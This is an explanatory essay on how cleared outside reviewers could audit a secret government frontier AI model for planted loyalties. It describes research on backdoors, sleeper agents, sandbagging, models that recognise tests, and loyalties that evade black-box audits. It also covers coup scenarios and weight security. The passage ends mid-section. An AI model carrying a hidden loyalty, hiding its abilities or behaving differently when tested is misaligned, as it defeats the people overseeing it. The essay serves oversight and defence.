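# Independent cleared reviewers for a classified national AI model

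## What is a classified national AI model, and why inspect it from outside?

A classified national AI model is a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) that a government builds, commissions or takes over and then keeps secret under national security law. The United States has no such model on the public record, but a commission that advises Congress has called for a program to build something close to one, and in July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have the Defense Department study the idea. If a government had such a model, the public, most officials and most researchers could not lawfully examine it, but cleared reviewers could. Cleared reviewers are people or bodies outside the chain of command of the organisation running the model (the program, for short) whose members may lawfully see its secrets. Nobody has yet set up such a body for a frontier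 model.

### What there is to inspect, and who may look

An AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run, alter and study the model. The weights start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict what comes next in a text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over trillions of words. Later rounds reward the model for good answers or finished tasks. Programmers don't write out the model's behaviour line by line, so an inspector can't tell what it will do by reading the file.

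Fine-tuning is an additional, much shorter round of training on a model that already works. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Someone else could use it to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and the altered file would still look like any other list of numbers.

Secrecy rules determine who can access that file. American officials with the authority to classify information mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm they expect its release would do to national security. A clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to one of those levels. Someone in the executive branch must also judge that the person has a "need to know", meaning that their official duties require that particular information. Even a general with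 a Top Secret clearance can't read every Top Secret file. For a would-be reviewer of a secret model, need to know may be a harder requirement to meet than the clearance, since the officials who judge it may work for the program, or for a president who wants the program left alone.

### What exists in December 2026

The US government today has companies' models on secret networks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google have signed agreements that let the Pentagon use their AI in classified systems. Until then, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI tool permitted to run there. The government also tests frontier models, some of them in secret. By early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to show the Commerce Department's Center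 for AI Standards and Innovation their new models before release, though officials were not blocking releases.

Congress has mostly looked at the same commercial products. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Most of these contractors also sell models to the public, so outside researchers can at least test models related to the ones the military uses. If a model existed only inside a classified program, they would have no related public model to test.

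A state-run frontier AI project has so far only been recommended. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended in its 2024 annual report "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" to describe the AI race in general, not to announce a government laboratory.

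The most concrete step is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a North Carolina Republican's amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have the Pentagon assess the value of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. The study would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staffing, security against Chinese and other spies, emergency plans and geopolitics, but not outside inspection. It would also consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The Pentagon would have to report every year to the two Armed Services committees on its preparations for such AI.

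The House adopted the amendment, but the vote is little evidence of what its members want. Amendment No. 153 passed by voice vote in a block of 54, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a running list of floor amendments. The House Rules Committee's one-line summary mentioned tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter hostile AI, so a member who relied on it would not have learned about a central project. The House passed the whole bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's own version had stalled a week earlier after a failed vote to take it up, and neither was law as of July 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for additions. The House's clause can become law only if the Senate accepts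 it, and even then it would produce only an assessment. The previous year's defence bill had similarly provided for a steering committee to forecast advanced AI and recommend policy, as Fox News reported.

Pressure for something stronger comes from several directions. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should expropriate the AI companies outright. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large ones, and some senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies about federal stakes. Owning shares is very different from running a secret model, but a government that owned the companies could start running one more easily.

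In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition is how an economy finds out which ideas work. Government ownership would replace it with political judgement, he says, because officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology should worry anyone who cares about free speech or innovation, and that broad taxes or generally applicable regulation could deal with the real problems. If he is right, a government should not have a classified national model at all. The opposing case is that a single project could ease the race between developers, spend more on safety and protect its weights better from theft. Outside reviewers matter if a government accepts that case, or if it takes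 control in a crisis before weighing the arguments.

### Secret loyalty and exclusive use

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the main argument for distrusting such a project's own leaders. Even dictators depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can stall. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that dependence, and it would then matter a great deal whom the systems obey.

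A leader might openly demand obedience, for example by insisting that military AI follow the commander-in-chief. A secret loyalty is a harder case for an inspector. A model with one has been trained to covertly advance the interests of one person or group while otherwise behaving normally. When the three wrote, in April 2025, developers could train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and putting a loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. They expect automation to remove this protection. Once AI systems do most of the research, a project's leader can order obedient ones to build the loyalty into the next model, with no human colleagues to object. That model then helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on, eventually to a model that operates drones or runs a ministry.

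Sometimes a leader could seize power through sole use of the best model, without needing it to have a hidden loyalty. There are good reasons to keep superhuman hacking or weapons design from the public and most employees, but a head of state can still demand access on national security grounds. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president does this after centralising AI development, then hacks the army's robots and dissolves the legislature. In another, the official appointed to run the government's project makes every new system loyal to himself and surrounds the White House. The scenarios are invented, but they show the problem with having a reviewer answer to the president, who misuses AI in the first, or to the project's director, who does so in the second.

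The two dangers also make each other worse. A model with a secret loyalty could deliberately do badly when outsiders tested it but work at full strength for its master, so nobody else would know how capable it was.

A hidden loyalty is harder to detect when one AI project is far ahead of the others. Forethought argues that no outsider then knows enough to check the project's work, and that the project's own audits are suspect because the AI systems carrying them out may share the loyalty. When several developers are about equally advanced, their systems can monitor one another, and experts elsewhere know roughly how to plant a loyalty and how to look for one. Forethought does not consider detection hopeless, even with a single leading project. Methods for finding loyalties may improve as fast as methods for hiding them, and auditors could fail for more ordinary reasons, such as having weaker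 AI than the project or too little access to the model's internals and training data. Experiments on deliberately altered models have begun to show how much that access matters.

Some evidence supports the technical half of the argument, since researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The political half relies on incentives and stories, and the paper names no leader who has attempted a coup this way. The whole argument assumes AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. It seems strong enough to justify designing an inspection regime in advance, but far too weak to support an estimate of the chance of a coup.

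### Why secrecy weakens the usual checks

Many people scrutinize a commercial model without being asked to. Customers notice odd answers, academics probe for weaknesses, competitors have an incentive to look for scandals, and former staff may talk to reporters. Classification shuts out most of these people, and need-to-know rules limit what each of the rest can see. An engineer who sees a strange batch of training data may never see the order that would explain it, and she may be committing a crime if she takes her concern to a newspaper.

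That leaves the program's lawyers, security officers and in-house testers. In a single chain of command, they all ultimately report to the same person. If that person is the problem, he can narrow the list of people with a need to know or move an inconvenient tester to other work, and give a security reason that nobody outside can check.

Gibbons compares the heads of today's AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with that arrangement, and members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. She thinks the nuclear analogy is misleading in other respects but right about the danger of making so much depend on single individuals. Moving frontier AI into one classified program would leave that danger in place, because it would replace several such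 individuals with one whose decisions would be secret.

### Sabotage and accident are different problems

A foreign intelligence service could also plant a hidden loyalty, and a tester might be unable to distinguish it from one that the program's director had ordered. If China were the suspect, the program's leaders would want the tampering found and would give testers full access, and the counter-espionage measures in Harrigan's amendment are meant for that job. But a director or president who had ordered a hidden loyalty would want to conceal it, and would also control the testers' access. Forethought considers leaders inside AI projects the greatest source of risk here, above foreign adversaries, and wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders.

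Models can also go wrong by accident, by picking up goals in training that their makers never chose. Honest leaders would want to hear about this, and nobody would have ordered it. When a loyalty is deliberate, somebody knows about it, and inserting it may have left traces in the training code and data. The paper therefore proposes that auditors read those as well as question the model. Solving the accidental problem would not solve the deliberate one, because a model that reliably follows instructions is very useful to someone planning a coup if he is the one instructing it. Both problems can also occur together. A leader might seize power with a model that only seemed loyal, and then lose that power to the model.

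### Three tests, five candidates

A reviewer's ability to act against a disloyal model depends on its access and its blocking power. Access is what the reviewer may see. Black-box access lets it only send the model inputs and read the outputs, while white-box access also lets it read the weights and the model's internal activity, and run modified copies. Blocking power is the legal or technical power to prevent or halt a deployment. Deployment has to include use inside the government and inside the program itself, because a loyalty that spreads from one generation of models to the next does so before the models reach any outside customer.

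Removal protection is a rule limiting when and why the executive may dismiss a reviewer. A president could also disable a reviewer without dismissing anyone, by withdrawing clearances or leaving seats empty. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power. It replies that some safeguards cannot be cancelled by any one person, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would never start without an easy chance. Both arguments are stronger if the president cannot easily remove the reviewer.

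A review body can do well on one criterion and badly on the others. The Commerce Department office that tests companies' models has access to them before release, but in May 2026 it was not blocking any of them. It also belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire at will.

For any centralised project, Forethought recommends oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied nations. Within the United States there are five plausible candidates:

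- Congressional committees, provided they hire staff who can test a model themselves and not just sit through briefings about it.
- An independent technical board, which Congress would have to create for the purpose.
- Other agencies' red teams, groups whose assignment is to find a system's faults by attacking or probing it.
- The national laboratories, whose scientists already do classified work on nuclear weapons.
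- Judges with technical advisers, who would rule on a deployment much as a special court already rules on some secret surveillance.

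## What must a reviewer see to find a secret loyalty?

Any of those five bodies would need enough access to tell an ordinary model from one with a secret loyalty. A program could grant access in steps, starting with a chat window and ending with the training records and the people who kept them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access similarly. Besides black-box and white-box access, it includes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. Each step allows new tests and reveals more of the program's secrets. Published experiments cover the first few steps fairly well but hardly cover the last ones.

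### Outputs only

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence of how the actual system would behave in use. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, saying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing.

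Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can prove a fault from one bad answer, but they can't rule one out however many good answers they get. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

Guessing is especially hard with a secret loyalty because it may show only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured this difficulty by altering models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise it behaved like a standard assistant. In test conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty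 appeared about 70% of the time at every size. In conversations about a different politician, it appeared at most 1% of the time.

The pair then audited the models with five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about the loyalty, wrote the opening words of its answer for it, and did the same in a supposedly private scratchpad. They also had the model continue plain text outside the chat format and let it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times on each model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge.

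| Level | What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty, by technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the name of the beneficiary | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both the circumstances and the beneficiary | 0–33% |

Knowing what kind of user triggered the behaviour didn't help at all, but knowing whom it served helped a little. Petri, an automated agent that holds longer audit conversations, did no better. Its scores for altered and unaltered models were about the same at the first four levels.

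A rate of 17% means five successes in 30 attempts, so a patient auditor who already had the right name would probably see something suspicious. The auditor would have trouble interpreting it, though, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger could discard the inventions only because they knew what they had planted. Of the transcripts their automated judge flagged, 67% were genuine. Petri had a similar problem at level 5. It drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the altered models, but the smallest unaltered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

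Swapping names is a partial remedy. When the pair repeated the fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names, they got a hit 18% of the time with the true beneficiary's name and 4% to 8% with the others. They suggest running this comparison for every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but warn that a broad search would cost too much. For a national model, the list of suspects might be short: the president, a few ministers, the program's director and their rivals. Fifty names, 100 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination come to 100,000 conversations, which a well-funded reviewer could afford. But circumstances are much harder to list than names, and a reviewer who left out the right one would be back at level 4.

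Black-box testing did better in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The rate rose to between 52% and 58% with the three best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts at once.

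Those figures somewhat overstate the agent's ability. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, whereas a real reviewer who named ten possible loyalties would have made at least nine false accusations. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, also show up in everyday answers. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22% across tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. However, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

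One of the 14 behaviours resembles a loyalty that depends on who is asking. The model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Lamerton and Roger found nothing with a similar technique at their first three levels, though they used far fewer prompts and a different kind of loyalty. The test takes little effort, so a reviewer should run it, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no secret loyalty.

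### The model's visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer might find passages there that weigh a politician's interests or identify the situation as a test, with no trace of either in the final answer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, lists monitoring this reasoning as one way to catch a compromised model in use.

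But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the computation behind its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the tool found signs in 16% of cases that the model had recognised it was being tested, though this never appeared in its written reasoning. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards, and a reviewer who reads only its reasoning might not notice.

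Nobody can check those percentages directly, because there is no independent record of what the model had recognised. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the tool was measuring something real.

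Two other results also suggest that a model's outputs and reasoning may be enough when its explanations of its own behavior are accurate. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that varies how faithful those explanations are, plain questioning did at least as well as any white-box method when they were faithful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose outputs readily described their planted bias (the correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect). However, someone who plants a secret loyalty will try to keep the model from revealing it, so reviewers can't count on accurate explanations.

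### Weights and internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. A reviewer with the weights can record these activations and calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output. According to Casper and colleagues, this makes searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour far more efficient than guesswork, but their evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers and chatbots, not from searches for secret loyalties.

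A reviewer can also train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the activations. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that probes could detect when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger cite this as a reason to hope that white-box methods would succeed where their black-box methods failed. But they didn't test any white-box methods, so their study doesn't show that having the weights would be enough.

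The best-known comparison of levels of access is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The result therefore can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more. Anthropic has since said that the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier rounds of this exercise did so by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data.

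Anthropic's newer tool was an attempt to do without the data. It uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals:

$$\text{error} = \lVert h - R(D(h)) \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *D* is the copy that describes it, and *R* is the copy that rebuilds it. With the tool, an automated auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately altered Claude model 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is substantial, but the auditor still failed in most runs.

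The descriptions are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions left out some of the information. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a phrase that appears nowhere in the conversation. The tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token in a 50,000-token transcript would take 15 million tokens.

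Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. To save compute, they also tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations. This worked for information spread over a long passage, such as signs that the model had made up a result, but worked badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at one point in the conversation. A loyalty that shows only briefly in the activations could also disappear in the average.

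To establish a loyalty, a reviewer has to know what the model would have done if someone else had stood to gain. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simpler question of this kind, whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and their improvements to the tool didn't help. They think activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, a reviewer with the weights would still have to swap the names in prompts and compare the model's answers.

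In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the investigating agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with plain chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, chased false leads from a noisy one, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the agent, and skilled people with more time might learn more from the same weights. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers measure such gains on behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning, and that the gains may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. A deliberate loyalty is closer to the implanted behaviours.

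Some backdoors may be undetectable by any inspection. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved this for certain models in 2022, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. One of their methods defeats all black-box testing, because without a secret key nobody can find even one input on which the altered and unaltered models differ. Another defeats an examiner who has the complete network and its training data, because it tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

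That second proof covers only some simple kinds of network, not large language models. A loyalty that acts in many situations may be easier to find than a backdoor that only one key activates, since the model must represent whom it serves. Still, no reviewer could honestly certify that a model has no backdoor. The proof also gives reviewers a reason to inspect how the program chose its random numbers, which they can't learn from the finished weights.

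### The right to train copies

A disloyal model might also hide its abilities from testers, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

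The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. They then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it also improved some honest models, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than tossing a coin would get on average.

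The right to train copies is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for finding out whether it was hiding something. A reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a secret model is may not need to determine its motive. But training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging didn't work, so the reviewer needs correct answers for the skill being tested. Taylor and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, write theirs. If the classified model were the most capable in the world, no stronger model could write the answers, and for some skills no human expert could either.

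Fine-tuning is less useful against the loyalty itself, because nobody knows in advance which answers to correct. A reviewer also can't count on training to remove a suspected backdoor. "Sleeper Agents" found that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training against them sometimes only hid them better.

### Training data and code

The training records may contain direct evidence of a loyalty, even if the finished model shows no sign of one in testing. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, in which the bad conversations were 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. Even when auditors were given the beneficiary's name, no black-box technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts on these versions. Lamerton and Roger then drew 100 conversations at random from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each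 was, from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for. Among the conversations given the top rating, five of seven were bad in the first set, three of five in the second and one of three in the third.

A small, cheap model found at least one real example in every set, and one is enough to start an investigation. These figures show how many of the flagged conversations were bad, but not how many bad ones the model missed. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about a dozen bad conversations, and only five got the top rating. The bad conversations also encouraged political violence, which any screener ought to notice, while examples that taught a model to slightly slant its policy advice would look much more innocent.

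How many records a reviewer has to read depends mainly on how rare the bad ones are. If a share *p* of the records is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 3.125% of the documents are bad, a sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. If only 250 in a billion are bad, the same sample has about one chance in 40,000, and the reviewer would need about 12 million documents for a 95% chance. One person reading a document a minute would take roughly 100 working years to get through them.

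The figure of 250 comes from research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, in which that many documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. Lamerton and Roger found that their loyalty took far more examples to instil than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. If a loyalty needed 40,000 bad records in a billion, a sample of 75,000 would probably include at least one of them. Sampling each stage of training separately also helps, because fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the text a model first learns from, and the same number of bad records makes up a larger share of them.

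A reviewer who samples a bad document may still fail to recognise it. A sample of 12 million documents would contain about three of the 250 bad documents. An automated screener that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000 would return those three among about 12,000 false alarms, if it flagged them at all. Developers can miss much more common faults in their own data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11% of the examples in one part of their training data were faulty, but only after the finished models began to write imaginary replies from the user.

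Reviewers may not be able to recognise some bad data even when they see it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this. They want developers to record which model generated each piece of artificial training text, because the effect works only between models with a common origin. A project that used each model to write training data for the next would need these records most.

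Better filters don't solve the problem either. By Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic, an attacker facing a filter that caught 99.9% of the bad text could plant a thousand times as much, and the planted text would still make up only 0.00029% of a very large model's training data. A director who wanted a loyalty could also have someone switch the filter off, so reviewers have reason to read the code as well as the data. The code shows which filters ran and how the program graded answers in the later rounds of training. A grader that favoured one person's interests could teach the model a loyalty without any suspicious documents.

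Data and weights are more useful together. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its activations and saw a fixation on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to search the training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English while their answers had not. The activations gave them something specific to search for, so they didn't have to rely on a random sample.

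### Earlier checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. With checkpoints from before and after each stage, a reviewer can look for what changed and match it to the data used in that stage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

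To find a secret loyalty, a reviewer would have to compare the model's activations with those of the original, or compare the two models' answers in situations where the loyalty would affect them. Comparing everyday answers would not be enough, because the main altered models in Lamerton and Roger predicted almost the same words as the originals in ordinary conversations.

The method also needs a starting checkpoint that doesn't contain the loyalty. If the loyalty came from the pretraining text, or from an earlier model that wrote some of the training data, every checkpoint the reviewer received might already contain it. Reviewers should therefore also have access to the model's predecessors. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a behaviour that developed gradually might be harder to detect.

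Checkpoints are useful only if they are genuine. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographically signed records of each one, together with its data sources, settings and test results, so that anyone can detect a later substitution. Ideally a reviewer could repeat part of the training and get the same weights, but training doesn't currently produce exactly the same result twice, and saving everything at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. So a reviewer would have to settle for a checkpoint from each major stage, signed when the program made it rather than when the reviewer asked for it.

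### Logs and staff

Logs can show who started a training run, who changed a dataset and who approved a deployment. A run that appears in the computing records but in none of the project's documents would be an obvious place to start. Banerjee and Aarne want these logs to be tamper-proof and more than one person to approve changes to datasets. Otherwise an insider with enough authority could edit the evidence.

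Reviewers should also use these records to build tests that look like real work, because models can recognise artificial tests. For a secret model, the only examples of real work are secret too. Without access to them, outsiders would have to test a model built for military planning or intelligence analysis on made-up tasks, which it might easily recognise as artificial.

Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as an unexplained order or a colleague who was moved after asking about a dataset. Staff can also explain how the system works, which saves a reviewer a lot of time. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning, and an auditor without their help would have to repeat that work.

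The auditors in the experiments above had no logs and could not question staff, so the case for giving reviewers both rests on common sense and on experience with other kinds of investigation. Either could still miss a secret loyalty. Employees may fear for their jobs or clearances, and each may know only a small part of the project. If AI systems did the work on a leader's orders, the leader might be the only human witness. The nearest substitute for another witness would be a complete record of the instructions people gave those systems.

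### A minimum list of access rights

No single kind of access has proved reliable, and the most successful audits combined several. A reviewer with the job of finding a secret loyalty would need at least the following:

- **Unrestricted queries.** The reviewer can send any input, write the start of the model's answer and read its full reasoning, with the program's filters on or off.
- **Weights and activations.** The reviewer can run its own tools on the complete model, wherever the program keeps it.
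- **Training of copies.** The reviewer can fine-tune copies on examples of its own choosing.
- **All training data and code.** This includes artificial text, filters, graders and the source of the random numbers. The reviewer draws its own samples and can search the whole collection.
- **Signed checkpoints.** There is one from each major stage, and the right extends to earlier models that supplied weights or training text.
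- **Logs.** They cover training runs, changes to data, approvals, instructions to AI systems and real use of the model.
- **Private interviews.** Staff can speak without their superiors in the room, and the reviewer chooses whom to call.
- **Computing power.** The reviewer needs enough to run and fine-tune the full model and to screen millions of documents. The AI systems that help it should come from outside the program, in case the program's own share the loyalty.
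- **Time.** Taylor and colleagues' testers had 240 person-hours for five models that were small by today's standards, and misjudged three. Work on a frontier model should begin during training, and the reviewer needs more time whenever the program changes the weights.

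## Where would the weights be examined, and is that the model in use?

Most of the access rights on that list require the weights, so the reviewer and the program would have to agree on where the weights are kept during the review. The reviewer could keep a copy in its own building, or work on machines it controls inside the program's secure site. It could also send its tests to the program, which would run them and return the results.

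| Arrangement | Who could steal the weights | Who could watch or tamper with the review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own copy | Spies who get into a second site, or the reviewer's staff | Hardly anyone in the program, provided the copy is genuine | A second high-security site with enough chips to run and fine-tune the model |
| Reviewer's machines on the program's site | The reviewer's staff, if they can beat the site's controls | The program's security staff, who run the building | Rooms, chips and delays |
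| Tests run by the program | Nobody new | Anyone in the program who handles the tests or results | Little money, but a much shallower review |

Most of the research on protecting weights concerns companies, but much of it applies to a government program. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. A classified national model would probably need level 5.

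### What each arrangement would involve

A reviewer with its own copy of the weights could run any test without the program's knowledge, and could keep working if the program turned hostile. But it would need a secure place to run the copy. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such a state. He expects full-scale level 5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. A reviewer could spend much less because it wouldn't train new models from scratch. Nevo also proposes small pilot sites that could run finished models but not carry out the main training. A reviewer's site might resemble one of those, with extra chips for fine-tuning.

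*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary set of level 5 rules, is the best guide for work inside the program's site. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave would sit in a single building, where all fine-tuning and all research on the model's internals would happen. Two authorised people must always be present. Only code that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively.

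The ban on interactive code would be a serious problem for an auditor, who may need each result to decide what to try next, as with Claude's stray Russian answers. If every step had to wait for a code review, an audit could take many times longer. Whoever approved the code would also find out what the auditor was looking for. To avoid this, someone outside the program could approve a general toolkit once, and the auditor could then choose inputs, layers and training examples freely.

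Even if the reviewers owned the machines, the program would still control the building's doors, power and network, so ownership would give them limited protection. The CIA, for example, searched computers that Senate investigators were using at a CIA site.

If the program ran the tests itself, it could train the model to pass them, run them on a different model or edit the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates unverified results from a developer as providing very little confidence on their own. Special hardware could make the results more trustworthy. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the model and the reviewer's tests both go into a sealed-off area of a processor, where neither side can read the other's material. Users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. This design suits a fixed batch of questions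 better than an open-ended investigation. It doesn't cover attacks that block the service, so a program could still end an audit by switching off the machine.

### Does a reviewer make theft more likely?

The obvious objection is that every added copy of the weights gives spies another target. RAND lists finding additional, less secure copies among 38 ways to steal weights, and advises companies to gather all copies on a few closely monitored systems. Reviewers would also be insiders, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy the weights.

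This is a good objection to giving a reviewer its own copy, and a program could reasonably refuse unless the second site were as secure as the first. It is a much weaker objection to work inside the program's site, because no copy leaves the building and reviewers rarely need to copy the file. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI labs doesn't require direct read access to the full weights. A reviewer can send requests to software that reads the weights and returns only answers or activations. RAND recommends copy-resistant software of this kind from level 3 upwards, and from level 4 it also recommends a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

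The limit works because weights are enormous and most test results are small:

$$\text{time to steal} = \frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{permitted output per day}}$$

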